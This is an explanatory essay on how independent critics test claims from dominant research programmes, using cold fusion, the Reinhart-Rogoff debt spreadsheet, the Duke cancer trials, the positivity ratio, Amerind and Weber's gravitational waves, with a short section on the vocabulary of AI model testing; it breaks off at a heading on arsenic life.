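# How independent experts challenge the claims of dominant research programmes, from the history of science to frontier AI

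## What counts as an independent rebuttal

An independent rebuttal is evidence or argument that a public claim is false or unsupported, from someone who neither belongs to nor depends on the group that made it. These rebuttals matter most when the claim comes from a dominant research programme, meaning a group, school or company whose methods, data and resources determine what a field accepts as established. Historians, philosophers and sociologists of science have long studied how outsiders challenge these programmes and why the challenges often fail. This has become a practical question in artificial intelligence, where the companies that build the most capable models also run many of the tests of what those models can do and how dangerous they are.

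Cold fusion is a well-documented example. On 23 March 1989 the electrochemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced at a press conference that they had produced nuclear fusion, the reaction that powers the sun, at room temperature in a small glass cell. They had passed a current through heavy water (water made with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen) between a platinum wire and a palladium rod, and they reported about four watts of heat for every watt they put in. The University of Utah, where Pons worked, promised an "inexhaustible source of energy" in the heading of its press release. Other laboratories began trying to repeat the experiment within hours. The American Physical Society's *Cold Fusion, Pulsars, and Z Particles at the APS Baltimore Meeting* (1989) reported that the nearly forty speakers at its special sessions on 1 and 2 May offered very little support for the Utah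 result. In November the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), written for the US Department of Energy, found the evidence unpersuasive. Thirty years later a team from several institutions tried again, and *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019) reported that the team had yet to find any sign of the effect.

### The four parts of a claim

The Utah announcement had four parts, and each could fail on its own. The data were the recorded temperatures, voltages and radiation detector counts. The measurement was the apparatus, calibration and arithmetic that turned those readings into a quantity such as watts of heat. The inference was that fusion had caused the measured results. The broad conclusion was that the world might have a new and nearly limitless supply of energy.

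A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) challenged the gamma-ray data. If fusion had released neutrons, the water around the cell would have captured some of them and emitted 2.22-million-electronvolt gamma rays. Pons and Fleischmann had published a spectrum with a peak that they took for this signal. The MIT physicists recorded their own spectrum for comparison. The published peak was narrower than the detector could have produced, and the curve lacked the bump that gamma rays leave when they scatter inside a detector. *Doubts Grow as Many Attempts at Cold Fusion Fail* (Levi, 1989), in the magazine *Physics Today*, reported that Pons and Fleischmann told a meeting in Los Angeles in May 1989 that they no longer had confidence in these readings.

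The heat was a harder target, because the critics had to show how careful chemists could get it wrong. Electrolysis splits heavy water into deuterium and oxygen, and the escaping gas carries chemical energy away with it. For a cell open to the air, experimenters therefore calculated:

excess power = heat output + (1.53 volts × current) − electrical power in

The middle term, the energy lost as gas, is correct only if none of the gas recombines inside the cell. Any gas that recombines gives its energy back as heat, and the formula then counts that energy twice. In a cell at 5 volts and 1 amp, complete recombination would appear as 1.53 watts of "excess" heat, about 31 per cent of the 5-watt input. The Energy Research Advisory Board panel pointed out that most of the claimed excesses were a good deal smaller than this correction.

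Nathan Lewis, an electrochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), found other weaknesses in the Utah measurement. Pons and Fleischmann had relied on rising bubbles to stir their cell. Lewis's group built a copy, working out its dimensions from newspaper photographs with Pons's finger for scale, and found that the temperature varied within it. Small errors in temperature led to large errors in calculated heat. *Quest for Fusion* (Engineering & Science, 1989), Caltech's own account of the episode, reports that the group also worked backwards from the Utah paper to the raw readings and found that all the largest heat figures had been calculated rather than measured. Those calculations assumed a cell voltage of 0.5 volts, which Lewis thought was about six times too low.

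Even if the heat had been real, the inference to fusion would have been doubtful. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they nearly always produce either helium-3 and a neutron or tritium and a proton, in about equal shares, so a watt of fusion heat should come with something like a trillion neutrons a second. Pons and Fleischmann's own paper reported about a billion times fewer than their heat required. This objection needed no laboratory work, and a nuclear physicist at Caltech saw the problem on the evening of the press conference. "If it were true, they'd both be dead," he told his colleague David Goodstein, who repeats the remark in *Whatever Happened to Cold Fusion?* (1994).

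The broad conclusion could be wrong even if fusion were taking place. Steven Jones of Brigham Young University, working separately from the Utah pair, reported neutrons from a similar cell but no heat. His neutrons implied a fusion rate roughly a hundred trillion times lower than the Utah pair's heat did. If Jones had been right, cold fusion would have been of great interest to physicists but useless for generating power. A team from Yale University and Brookhaven National Laboratory then used a more sensitive detector and found no neutrons at Jones's level either.

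The Energy Research Advisory Board panel treated these questions separately and reached a weaker but, for 1989, more accurate verdict than "cold fusion is false". Among groups with published or submitted results, it counted five that saw excess heat and thirteen that did not. It found no convincing evidence that useful energy would result or that the reported heat was tied to a nuclear process. It also said that some observations were "not yet invalidated", including sudden bursts of heat that calibration errors alone could not explain.

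### Who the outsiders are

Lewis worked at a different institution from the people he was checking, but he was trained in the same craft. Such a critic knows where an experiment of this type usually goes wrong. *Searches for low-temperature nuclear fusion of deuterium in palladium* (1989) could report a null result across many electrolytes and metal treatments because the Caltech group knew which variations a fellow electrochemist would ask about. But people with the same training may also have the same blind spots.

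The physicists who joined Lewis came from an adjacent field, the study of slow fusion reactions inside stars. None of them knew much electrochemistry, but they had a neutron detector about 100,000 times as sensitive as Utah's. Specialists from an adjacent field can also notice an assumption that a field has stopped examining. In March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared that COVID-19 was not airborne. Within days Lidia Morawska, an aerosol specialist in Brisbane, led a group of aerosol researchers and ventilation engineers who told the agency that it was. Scientific American's *What Happens When an Entire Generation of Scientists Changes Its Mind* traces the WHO's resistance partly to the old fight against the theory that bad air causes disease, which left infection experts assuming that nearly all germs travel in short-range droplets. The agency changed its position in stages,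 the last in December 2021.

Amateurs have no professional post in the field, but they sometimes have evidence that the professionals lack. The French Academy once dismissed ordinary people's reports of stones falling from the sky, which were in fact meteorites. Campanario and Martin use this example in *Challenging dominant physics paradigms* (2004) to show official expertise at its most dogmatic. Amateurs usually struggle to get anyone to look at their evidence, because scientists are busy and give most of their attention to people in their own small networks.

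A commercial rival has the money, the equipment and a strong motive to find fault, but the same motive may lead it to exaggerate a flaw or keep quiet about a test that its competitor passed. None of the main critics of cold fusion was a commercial rival, although the University of Utah had filed patent applications and its president proposed that Congress put $25 million into a research centre, money that other physicists could also have used. A rival's interest is a reason to ask for any results the rival did not publish, but does not make its argument wrong.

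Whoever the critic is, the evidence must also be independent, meaning that it isn't prone to the same errors as the evidence it challenges. The same applies to confirmations. Robert Huggins at Stanford University appeared to confirm the excess heat reported in Utah, but his colleague Walter Meyerhof calculated that there should be no excess and attributed part of it to an unstirred solution, the same fault that Lewis had found in Utah's method. A team at the Georgia Institute of Technology withdrew a report of neutrons after learning that its detector gave false readings when the temperature changed. Ten laboratories using that detector would have provided little more evidence than one. Heat measurements and neutron counts are prone to different errors, which is why the absence of neutrons was such strong evidence against the heat claim.

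### Four outcomes

A check can refute a claim, as the MIT comparison refuted the Utah gamma-ray evidence.

A rebuttal can also narrow a claim. Until 1956 physicists believed that the laws of physics were the same for every process and its mirror image. Chen Ning Yang and Tsung-Dao Lee noticed that nobody had tested this for the weak nuclear force, which is responsible for radioactive decay. Chien-Shiung Wu's team tested it and found that the rule did not hold. The rule still held for the other forces, so physicists kept it for those.

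Some challenges end up confirming the claim. For sixty years, Newton's theory seemed to predict only about half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point where its orbit comes closest to the Earth, and a few people proposed changing the law of gravity. In 1750 Alexis Clairaut found that the mistake was in the mathematics used to apply the law, not in the law itself. Kuhn (1962), in *The Response to Crisis*, presents this as a case where patience was rewarded.

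Finally, the original claim may turn out to be an understatement. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Karl Müller announced a material that conducted electricity without resistance at temperatures up to 30 kelvins, close to what physicists thought was the limit. Within months, as Goodstein recounts, others had found materials that did so at up to 100 kelvins. The WHO's claim, which aerosol researchers challenged, also turned out to be an understatement, with more serious consequences because it concerned a danger.

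### What four theories imply for a critic's chances

Of the accounts of science considered here, the sociologist Robert Merton's is the most encouraging for critics. *The Normative Structure of Science* (Merton, 1942) names four norms that scientists hold one another to. One is organised scepticism, which means suspending judgement and examining beliefs by evidence and logic, whoever holds them. Another is universalism, the rule that a claim's source has no bearing on its truth. Merton recalled that when the Royal Society wanted to exclude the tradesman John Graunt, Charles II rebuked it and told it to admit any others like him. On this view a critic with good evidence should win, whatever the critic's rank. But Merton also held that findings must be open to testing and not kept secret, and that the system of control weakens when experts address a lay public instead of their peers. His norms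 also describe what scientists approve of, which is not always what they do. Campanario and Martin cite Ian Mitroff's study of scientists on the Apollo moon programme, in which contrary evidence seemed to have little influence on researchers' views and the top scientists were often the most committed to theirs. Mitroff proposed "organized dogmatism" as a norm of equal weight.

Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, expected far more resistance. In his account, every paradigm, meaning a field's shared assumptions and standard practices, faces anomalies, or results that do not fit it. Scientists set an anomaly aside or blame the investigator, and they abandon the paradigm only when they have another to replace it. A critic who brings only a contrary result should therefore expect to lose. In cold fusion the roles were reversed, because the Utah result was the anomaly and nuclear physics was the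 paradigm. Goodstein, a friend of the Caltech critics, concedes that cold fusion failed above all because it contradicted prevailing theory. That is fair but incomplete, since the critics also ran cells for weeks in the hope of seeing something, and their experiments located the errors. According to Scientific American, complete reversals occur mostly in young fields that have not yet tested their founding beliefs, or where politics has forced an early answer. In a mature field, a critic of the basics is unlikely to succeed, often for the good reason that the basics have survived many tests.

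In 1970 the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos divided a research programme into a hard core of principles that its members will not give up and a protective belt of lesser assumptions that they will. When a critic produces contrary evidence, the members change an assumption in the belt and keep the core. Something like this happened with cold fusion in April 1989, when a rumour spread that the palladium had to be cast. The Caltech group spent a night melting metal in a borrowed furnace, then learned that Pons and Fleischmann had used ordinary extruded wire. Other explanations for failure included the size of the electrodes, the length of the run and unknown impurities. Lakatos thought such adjustments could be legitimate, depending on whether they led to new predictions that came true or only absorbed one failure after another. A critic working on his terms will seldom defeat a programme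 with a single result, and does better to keep a record of the adjustments.

The sociologist Harry Collins used the term "core set" for the few specialists who actually test a disputed claim and whose agreement ends the argument for everybody else. About forty people spoke on cold fusion in Baltimore, but Goodstein judged that only two talks really mattered, those by Lewis and the Caltech theorist Steven Koonin. A critic's chances therefore depend on joining the core set, which means persuading its members that the critic's test was competent. This is hard when believers can dismiss any failed repetition as a cell that did not work for unknown reasons, as the Energy Research Advisory Board panel complained. Collins called this circularity the "experimenter's regress". Not everyone accepts the core set's verdict. In December 1993, about 250 scientists met in Hawaii for the fourth international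 conference on cold fusion, with almost no contact with the rest of physics.

### The vocabulary of AI testing

Claims about AI models can be divided into the same parts. The data are the records of what a model did in a test, and the measurement turns them into a score. The inference is that the score shows an ability or a tendency, and the broad conclusion may be that the model is safe to release. Six terms recur in disputes over these steps.

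- A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest current level of ability. The companies that train such models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are frontier developers.
- A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, which lets people compare one model with another.
- A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. The same model can score quite differently in two harnesses.
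- Elicitation is the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's best performance, for instance by rewriting the instructions or allowing more attempts. A tester who finds no dangerous ability after weak elicitation is in the position of a chemist who switched the cell off too early.
- A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from one moment in its training. An outsider who tested an early checkpoint may have tested something different from the product that the public received.
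- A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a new model, describing how the company tested it and what the tests found.

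## Checking the original data and calculations

Lewis's group at Caltech had to reconstruct the raw temperature readings of the Utah cells from a published paper. A reanalysis, or new analysis of the data behind the original claim, is easier when the critic can get those data directly. The critic then tries to reproduce the published figure, because until they can, they don't know what the original researchers did. After that, the critic changes one choice at a time (which cases to include, how to weight them, which constants to use) and records how much the answer changes. The reanalysis confirms the conclusion if it holds under every reasonable alternative. If changing one choice makes the conclusion disappear, the remaining question is whether the original choice was right.

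### Weighting: public debt and economic growth

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published "Growth in a Time of Debt", a paper on how fast economies grow at different levels of public debt. They took 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009 and sorted each country's years into four groups by the ratio of debt to gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what a country produces in a year). Average growth was 4.1 per cent where debt was below 30 per cent of GDP, 2.8 per cent in each of the two middle groups, and −0.1 per cent where debt exceeded 90 per cent. The paper appeared while governments were arguing over spending cuts after the financial crisis. A budget plan that the US House of Representatives passed in 2013 cited it as the only evidence on how high debt affects growth.

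Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, repeatedly failed to reproduce these averages. His teachers assumed the mistake was his. Robert Pollin recalled thinking, "He's a student; he's got to be wrong" (World Economic Forum, *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion*, 2013). Reinhart and Rogoff had put their country data online, but not the exact series, years and methods behind the paper. In April 2013 they sent Herndon their working spreadsheet, which let him come very close to the published numbers.

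Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, identified three main problems. A spreadsheet formula stopped five rows too early, omitting Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Reinhart and Rogoff also left out the first post-war years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, when their debt was high. They averaged each country's high-debt years, then averaged those results, so every country counted equally however many years it contributed. The table compares their calculation with one that uses all the available years and counts each year equally.

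| Country | High-debt years, full data | Growth in original (%) | Weight in original (%) | Growth, full data (%) | Weight, full data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 5 | – | 0 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Belgium | 25 | – | 0 | 2.6 | 22.7 |
| Canada | 5 | – | 0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Greece | 19 | 2.9 | 14.3 | 2.9 | 17.3 |
| Ireland | 7 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 2.4 | 6.4 |
| Italy | 10 | 1.0 | 14.3 | 1.0 | 9.1 |
| Japan | 11 | 0.7 | 14.3 | 0.7 | 10.0 |
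| New Zealand | 5 | −7.9 | 14.3 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| United Kingdom | 19 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 2.4 | 17.3 |
| United States | 4 | −2.0 | 14.3 | −2.0 | 3.6 |
| All | 110 | −0.1 | 100 | 2.2 | 100 |

The original average is easy to rework:

(2.9 + 2.4 + 1.0 + 0.7 − 7.9 + 2.4 − 2.0) ÷ 7 = −0.5 ÷ 7 ≈ −0.1

New Zealand's figure came from a single year, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6 per cent (a copying error changed this to 7.9). Britain's was an average over nineteen years, 1946 to 1964. Both countries counted equally, each as one-seventh of the final average. Without New Zealand, the average for the remaining six countries is +1.2 per cent. Averaging growth across all 110 country-years in the full data gives +2.2 per cent.

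The negative figure came mainly from the combination of missing years and country weighting, not from the spreadsheet error, which became famous and which the World Economic Forum's guide blamed. The full data give an average of 2.2 per cent, and any one of the three problems alone lowers it only to 1.9. The spreadsheet error and the country weighting together lower it to 1.4, but the missing years and the country weighting together lower it to 0.3. New Zealand's growth in the four missing years was +7.7, +11.9, −9.9 and +10.8 per cent. Without them, only one bad year remained for New Zealand, and the weighting gave that year as much influence as nineteen British years.

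Reinhart and Rogoff (2013), in *Errata*, accepted the spreadsheet error, which they found had lowered the high-debt average by 0.3 points, but rejected the criticism of their weighting. Rogoff (2013), in *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, called the method completely normal and said it stops one country's peculiarities from dominating the result. This argument has some merit. Growth in one year resembles growth in the next, so nineteen British years hold less information than nineteen years from nineteen countries, as Herndon and colleagues conceded. James Hamilton, a specialist in this kind of statistics, also thought it unjustified to call the method deeply flawed. But none of this explains why a country with one year of data should count as much as a country with nineteen.

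The result did not hold even with Reinhart and Rogoff's preferred weighting. Restoring New Zealand's figures for 1948 and 1949, while still weighting countries equally, raised average growth in the high-debt category to 1.0 per cent. Also switching to a different historical series for New Zealand, in which 1951 was a boom year with growth of at least 13.9 per cent, raised it to 2.0 per cent.

Rogoff also complained that the critics had attacked the weakest of four estimates. He and Reinhart had always preferred the median, the middle value, which extreme years affect less. Their published median growth rate was 1.6 per cent for high-debt countries, against 2.9 per cent for the group with the next-highest debt. Their own corrections raised the high-debt median to 1.9 or 2.5 per cent, depending on which data series they used for New Zealand. He denied that they had ever meant 90 per cent as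 a sharp threshold, and quoted their 2010 comparison with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, where nobody thinks that a crash is unlikely at 54 and near certain at 56.

The reanalysis therefore narrowed the claim. The collapse in growth when debt exceeded 90 per cent of GDP was an artefact, but growth was still somewhat lower in high-debt years, and the spreadsheet could not show whether debt slowed growth or slow growth raised debt. Ten years later, Heimberger (2023), in *Do higher public debt levels reduce economic growth?*, pooled 816 estimates from 47 studies. On average, a 10-percentage-point increase in debt relative to GDP was associated with annual growth 0.14 percentage points lower. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results, he could not rule out zero effect, and he found no universal threshold.

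### Data handling: the Duke cancer signatures

Each side could defend its method of averaging the debt figures, but some faults cannot be defended. In November 2006 researchers at Duke University published the first of several papers on predicting which chemotherapy drugs would work for which patients. They used microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, on cancer cells grown in the laboratory. For each drug, they compared cells it killed easily with cells that resisted it, picked out the genes whose activity differed, and condensed those genes' activity into a few summary scores. They fitted a statistical model to distinguish sensitive from resistant cells by these scores, then applied it to patients' tumours. In 2007 Duke began clinical trials that used these "signatures" to choose patients' treatment.

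Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, of the University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center, applied the same method to public data. *Genomic Signatures* (Baggerly and Coombes, 2009), a set of lecture slides, shows that their model did not divide the test samples into sensitive and resistant groups, although it should have. The published descriptions were not detailed enough to explain why, so Baggerly and Coombes worked backwards from the results to try to determine which cells the Duke team had used, which genes it had selected, how it had built the models and what it had predicted. They called this "forensic bioinformatics".

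In *Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines*, Baggerly and Coombes (2009) presented five case studies in which most of the errors were very simple. A common one was an offset, in which one column of a table shifts by a row relative to the next. Each measurement then sits beside the name of a neighbouring gene, so the wrong genes are listed as important. Nobody would notice this by looking at the table, because the names and numbers are all genuine. In another error, the labels for sensitive and resistant cells were swapped. A model built on swapped labels can still separate the two groups well, but it may recommend the drug for the patients it is least likely to help. Baggerly and Coombes warned that the errors might be putting patients in the trials at risk.

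Duke suspended the trials and called in outside reviewers, who approved the work. According to Fierce Biotech's *Duke/Potti data probe taking positive turn*, the reviewers did not know that the MD Anderson pair had meanwhile told Duke that the team's data did not match the public database they came from. Duke restarted the trials. In July 2010 the newsletter The Cancer Letter revealed that Anil Potti, one of the lead researchers, had misstated his credentials. That month, the *Duke Scandal Timeline* records, 31 biostatisticians and bioinformatics experts wrote to the director of the US National Cancer Institute about the prediction models, and Duke suspended the trials again. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), Duke ended two of the trials on 4 November 2010 and the third on 3 February 2011. Duke's Joseph Nevins retracted one of the key papers.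 The Cancer Letter's *Duke Scandal* coverage reports that Duke had had the evidence behind a retraction since the previous November.

### Mathematics: the critical positivity ratio

A critic can also vary the choices in a mathematical model. In 2005 the psychologists Barbara Fredrickson and Marcial Losada claimed that people flourish when their ratio of positive to negative emotions lies between 2.9013 and 11.6346, and languish outside that range. They applied the lower figure to individuals, couples and groups of any size. By April 2013 other scholars had cited the paper 322 times, and Fredrickson had written a popular book about it. Nicholas Brown, a newcomer to psychology, doubted that any fact about human feelings could hold to five significant digits. He took the problem to the physicist and mathematician Alan Sokal and the psychologist Harris Friedman.

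The figures came from the Lorenz equations, which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of convection, the circulation of a heated fluid:

dX/dt = −σX + σY

dY/dt = rX − Y − XZ

dZ/dt = −bZ + XY

Here X, Y and Z describe the fluid's motion and temperature differences, and each equation gives how fast one of them changes. The constants σ, b and r describe the fluid and its flow, and r measures roughly how strongly the fluid tends to circulate. With Lorenz's values of σ = 10 and b = 8/3, a steady flow is stable while r is below σ(σ + b + 3) ÷ (σ − b − 1), or about 24.74. Above that, the motion becomes chaotic, never settling down or repeating itself.

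Losada watched 60 business teams of eight people in meetings and classified their remarks. In the Lorenz equations, he relabelled X as the balance of inquiry and advocacy, Y as the balance of attention to others and to oneself, and Z as the ratio of positivity to negativity. For the parameter r, he used a count of the statistical links between team members' behaviour, which averaged 32 in the best teams, 22 in middling ones and 18 in the worst. In *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking*, Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2013) found no sign that he had fitted the equations to measurements of a meeting. The published curves were computer simulations of the equations with the axes renamed.

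Equations of this type apply only if the variables change smoothly, without chance events or outside influence, and at rates that depend only on their present values. A meeting would fit the last condition only if its members had no memory. Losada did not argue that these conditions held, or explain why the Lorenz equations in particular should apply.

The number 2.9013 required one more step. In a second paper Losada and a colleague, Emily Heaphy, linked the positivity ratio to the count of links, c:

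positivity ratio = (c − 16 − 1) ÷ b

For the best teams, the formula gives 5.625, close to the observed 5.614. But the 16 in the formula was only the starting value of Z in the simulation, which has no bearing on where such a chaotic system ends up. Fredrickson and Losada then put in the threshold of chaos, 24.7368, and got 7.7368 ÷ (8/3) = 2.9013. Brown and colleagues changed one constant, σ, from 10 to 16. Lorenz had taken the value 10 from an earlier researcher, who chose it for convenience. With σ = 16, the equations behave in much the same way, but the threshold of chaos moves to 28.108 and the "critical" ratio becomes 4.17.

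Fredrickson did not defend the model in *Updated Thinking on Positivity Ratios* (2013), writing that she had "neither the expertise nor the insight" to do so alone. Losada declined to respond in the journal, but told The Daily Tar Heel (2013), a student newspaper, that new data from hundreds of teams supported a threshold of 3. He and Fredrickson formally withdrew the modelling. She kept a weaker claim, "higher is better, within bounds", and pointed to two student samples in which flourishing students had average ratios of 3.2 and 3.4, and the others 2.3 and 2.1. Her critics had never disputed that happier people might do better. She also cited a study of 239 adults that is hard to reconcile with a single threshold for everybody, because the results for the young fitted a threshold near 3, but even languishing people in middle and old age had ratios at or above it.

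### Method: the Amerind language family

Sometimes the fault lies in a procedure that would support the claim with almost any data. In 1987 the linguist Joseph Greenberg placed all the native languages of the Americas except Eskimo-Aleut and Na-Dene in a single family, Amerind. Linguists usually establish a family by finding regular sound correspondences, such as the English *f* that matches a Latin *p* in *father* and *pater*, *foot* and *pedem*, *fish* and *piscis*. Greenberg instead compared word lists from many languages at once, looking for words similar in sound and meaning, a method he called multilateral comparison. Specialists in American languages, with Lyle Campbell among the fiercest, objected that chance alone produces many such resemblances.

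Suppose that, for a given meaning, the word in one language has a probability *p* of accidentally resembling the word in another. The probability that it resembles none of the words in *n* other languages is (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one accidental match is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the chance *p* of a false match with any one language is 0.02, the chance of at least one false match is 18 per cent with ten languages and about 64 per cent with fifty (1 − 0.98^50). A linguist who accepts looser resemblances, or lets "hand" match "finger" or "give", raises *p*. At *p* = 0.05, the chance with fifty languages is 92 per cent.

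Chance matches turn up between real languages too. *Ringe Revisited* compares a list of 100 basic words in English and Hawaiian. About 8 per cent of the English words begin with *h* and 11 per cent of the Hawaiian words with *l*, so chance should pair the two sounds about 0.88 times in 100 words. The list has three such pairs: *hair* and *lauoho*, *hand* and *lima*, *hear* and *lohe*. The usual formula for rare events gives a probability of about 6 per cent for three or more pairs by chance, and a table of every combination of first sounds has many places where such a count could occur.

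Greenberg's defence was that comparing many languages makes accidents less likely, because the same accident would have to happen repeatedly. If p = 0.02, the probability that a word matches its counterparts in five other named languages is 0.02^5, about three in a billion. This arithmetic is correct, but it applies only when the linguist names the languages beforehand and requires a match in all of them. If the linguist instead searches fifty languages and keeps whichever few agree, the word for a given meaning will match by accident in three or more of them about 8 per cent of the time. A search through 300 meanings would then yield about two dozen convincing-looking sets by chance.

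One weakness of the formula is that it treats the languages as separate draws. Fifty languages from ten established families are closer to ten draws than to fifty. Greenberg's critics sometimes got their mathematics wrong too. The historical linguist Donald Ringe accused him of innumeracy, and *Glass Houses* (1996) shows that the accusation rested on an elementary misunderstanding, though it grants that Ringe's conclusions were "not completely off the mark". McLaughlin (1998) found linguists still divided over whether comparing many languages at once makes chance resemblances more or less of a problem. In Greenberg's favour, he had used much the same method to sort the languages of Africa into four families, a scheme that most specialists adopted at least as a working classification.

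Genetics later gave Greenberg some support. In *Reconstructing Native American population history* (2012), David Reich and colleagues compared DNA from 52 Native American and 17 Siberian groups. Most of the American groups descended entirely from one founding population. Speakers of Eskimo-Aleut languages got almost half of their ancestry from a second migration from Asia, and the Chipewyan, who speak a Na-Dene language, got about a tenth of theirs from a third migration. The three migrations match Greenberg's three language families. But people can adopt a new language without changing their ancestry, and a single founding population may have spoken several languages. The DNA makes a common ancestor for the Amerind languages more plausible, but it doesn't make Greenberg's word lists better evidence for one, and most specialists still reject Amerind as a family.

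### The limits of reanalysis

Critics of Amerind could work from Greenberg's published word lists, but many critics have to ask for the data they need. In 2010 the economist Dean Baker requested the data for "Growth in a Time of Debt" and got no reply. Rogoff said in 2015 that Reinhart had found the email insulting, and that they had posted their country data in 2010 although the journal did not require it. An outsider did not get the working spreadsheet and find the errors until almost three years after Baker's request. Companies can prevent such checks entirely by withholding their test data.

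Published summaries can sometimes fill part of the gap. When Fredrickson told her critics that the raw data from the two student samples no longer existed, they turned to the averages and test statistics in the 2005 paper. In the first sample, 36 flourishing students had an average ratio of 3.2 and 51 others had 2.3, and the test comparing the two averages gave t = 2.32. The formula for that test contains the spread of the individual ratios, so they could solve for it:

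spread = (3.2 − 2.3) ÷ (2.32 × √(1/36 + 1/51)) ≈ 1.78

The ratios of the students who were not flourishing varied so widely around 2.3 that many of these students must have had ratios above 2.9013. In *The Persistence of Wishful Thinking*, Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2014) estimate that about 36 per cent did, assuming an equal spread in both groups and a bell-shaped distribution.

Their first critique, in 2013, had shown that the mathematics gave no reason to believe in a tipping point, but they had admitted that they could not prove there wasn't one. The calculation from the students' ratios went further and gave evidence that the claim was false, because if 2.9013 were a real tipping point, nearly all the students who were not flourishing should have had ratios below it.

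A reanalysis also keeps any errors in the data it reuses. Herndon and colleagues corrected the treatment of New Zealand, but they used the same growth series as Reinhart and Rogoff. Rogoff later reported that this series probably contained a transcription error for the early post-war years. Official GDP statistics for New Zealand begin only in 1955, so recalculation could not settle whether 1951 was a slump or a boom.

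## Repeating the experiment

A replication, in which other people run the experiment again, produces new data and can expose errors that a reanalysis would miss. But if the second experiment gives a different result, somebody has to decide which one went wrong, and Harry Collins argued that this is much harder than it sounds.

### The experimenter's regress

Collins (1985), in *Changing Order*, based his argument on years of interviews with physicists. Feiten, in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a set of seminar slides on the book, quotes the main passages. The steps are:

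1. A difficult experiment takes skill that written instructions cannot fully pass on. A failed repetition may only mean that the second team did it badly.
2. Scientists normally judge competence by the result. People who build a laser know that they have built it properly when it produces a beam. In the same way, a good detector is one that gives the right result.
3. In a disputed case, the right result is the very thing in dispute. If the effect is real, a good detector will register it. If it isn't, a good detector will register nothing.
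4. To find out whether the effect is real, scientists need a good detector, which takes them back to the second step.

Collins concluded that repetition cannot end such a dispute by itself, and that something else has to break the circle.

### Weber's gravitational waves

His main example was the search for gravitational waves, the faint ripples that general relativity predicts from violent events in space. In the 1960s Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland hung a large aluminium bar in a vacuum, shielded it from outside vibration, and attached crystals that turned its movements into an electrical signal. The bar always moved slightly, so a single peak in the signal meant little. Weber therefore ran two bars far apart and counted the peaks that appeared in both at once. He then shifted one record in time and counted again. Matches between the shifted records had to be accidental, so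 a higher count without the shift suggested that something had shaken both bars together. In 1969 he claimed about seven detections a day.

This was about a thousand times the rate physicists expected from Einstein's theory. Weber also reported that his events followed a 24-hour cycle, peaking when the bars were lined up with the centre of the galaxy, which at first made the claim more believable. But the Earth does not block gravitational waves, so the peaks should have come every 12 hours. The 24-hour cycle later disappeared from his data.

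Six other groups built detectors, and none of them found Weber's events. *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (Franklin 2010) describes how the groups checked their own work. They exchanged data and analysis programs, put pulses of known energy into their bars, and showed that they could detect them. Weber used a different, nonlinear formula to pick signals out of the noise, so they also tried that formula on their own data and still found nothing. Ronald Drever's group tested Weber's suggestion that a bar might store energy that a passing wave would release, making the bar unusually sensitive. For two months the group fed in pulses slightly too weak to register, and none became detectable.

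Weber's own analysis also had faults. He admitted that a programming error had produced false coincidences. He also reported coincidences between two detectors whose data had been recorded four hours apart.

The failed repetitions did not end the dispute straight away. Weber criticised all six, and his critics criticised five of them. *Son of Seven Sexes* (Collins, 1981) describes the results as ambiguous, because a detector that found no signal could mean either that there were no waves or that the experimenter lacked skill. Richard Garwin was the first to state in print, without hedging, that Weber was wrong, and others then did the same. A member of Garwin's group told Collins that an ordinary paper reporting no signal "would have just sunk without trace". By 1975 nearly all physicists had rejected Weber's claim, though he defended it until his death in 2000.

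### Whether calibration settled the matter

Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher of science, thinks that ordinary scientific reasoning was enough. Experimenters put calibration pulses into the detector themselves, so everyone knows the right result. The critics' detectors registered these pulses, but neither Weber nor his critics could find them using Weber's formula.

Collins answered that a calibration pulse is only a substitute for a gravitational wave. An electrical pulse pushes on one end of the bar, whereas a wave would act on all of it. Because of this difference, one experimenter tried calibrating his detector with a small rotating bar instead. Collins thinks that Weber could have held out longer by rejecting the electrical test. Weber accepted it, and when his formula did badly on short pulses, he concluded that real gravitational waves must come in longer ones. Defenders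 can often rescue a measurement this way, by changing their description of what is being measured. Weber's new description could be tested, however, and Drever had already looked for longer pulses and found none.

The four-hour mistake is a bigger problem for Collins. No wave could have caused coincidences between records made four hours apart, so Weber's method should have found no surplus, whatever anyone believed about gravitational waves, but it did find one. This test didn't require a substitute signal or agreement about what a good detector should find.

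Collins also asked physicists why they trusted some of the experiments more than others. Their reasons included the experimenter's personality, nationality and university, and he inferred that no set of scientific criteria could have decided the question. Feiten points out that this does not follow, because people may use poor criteria even when better ones exist.

But Franklin's account doesn't explain everything either. Critics had accused Weber of adjusting his threshold, the size at which a peak counted as a signal, until he got the result he wanted. In 1976 he published results for a range of thresholds, and the surplus of coincidences appeared at all of them. At the lowest it was 2.1 standard deviations above the accidental rate, which chance produces fairly often, and at some others it was more than 4, which chance rarely produces. Franklin found that nobody tried to answer these results.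 Weber's 1970 paper received 149 citations and the 1976 defence only 14, three of them from Weber. Physicists had stopped listening to him, which may have been a sensible use of their time.

Franklin is right that the physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's claim. Collins gives the better account of when and how they rejected it. He denies having argued that they were irrational or that replication is impossible. Physicists first detected a gravitational wave in 2015, using far more sensitive instruments, and it was much too weak for Weber's bars to have registered.

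### The arsenic life claim

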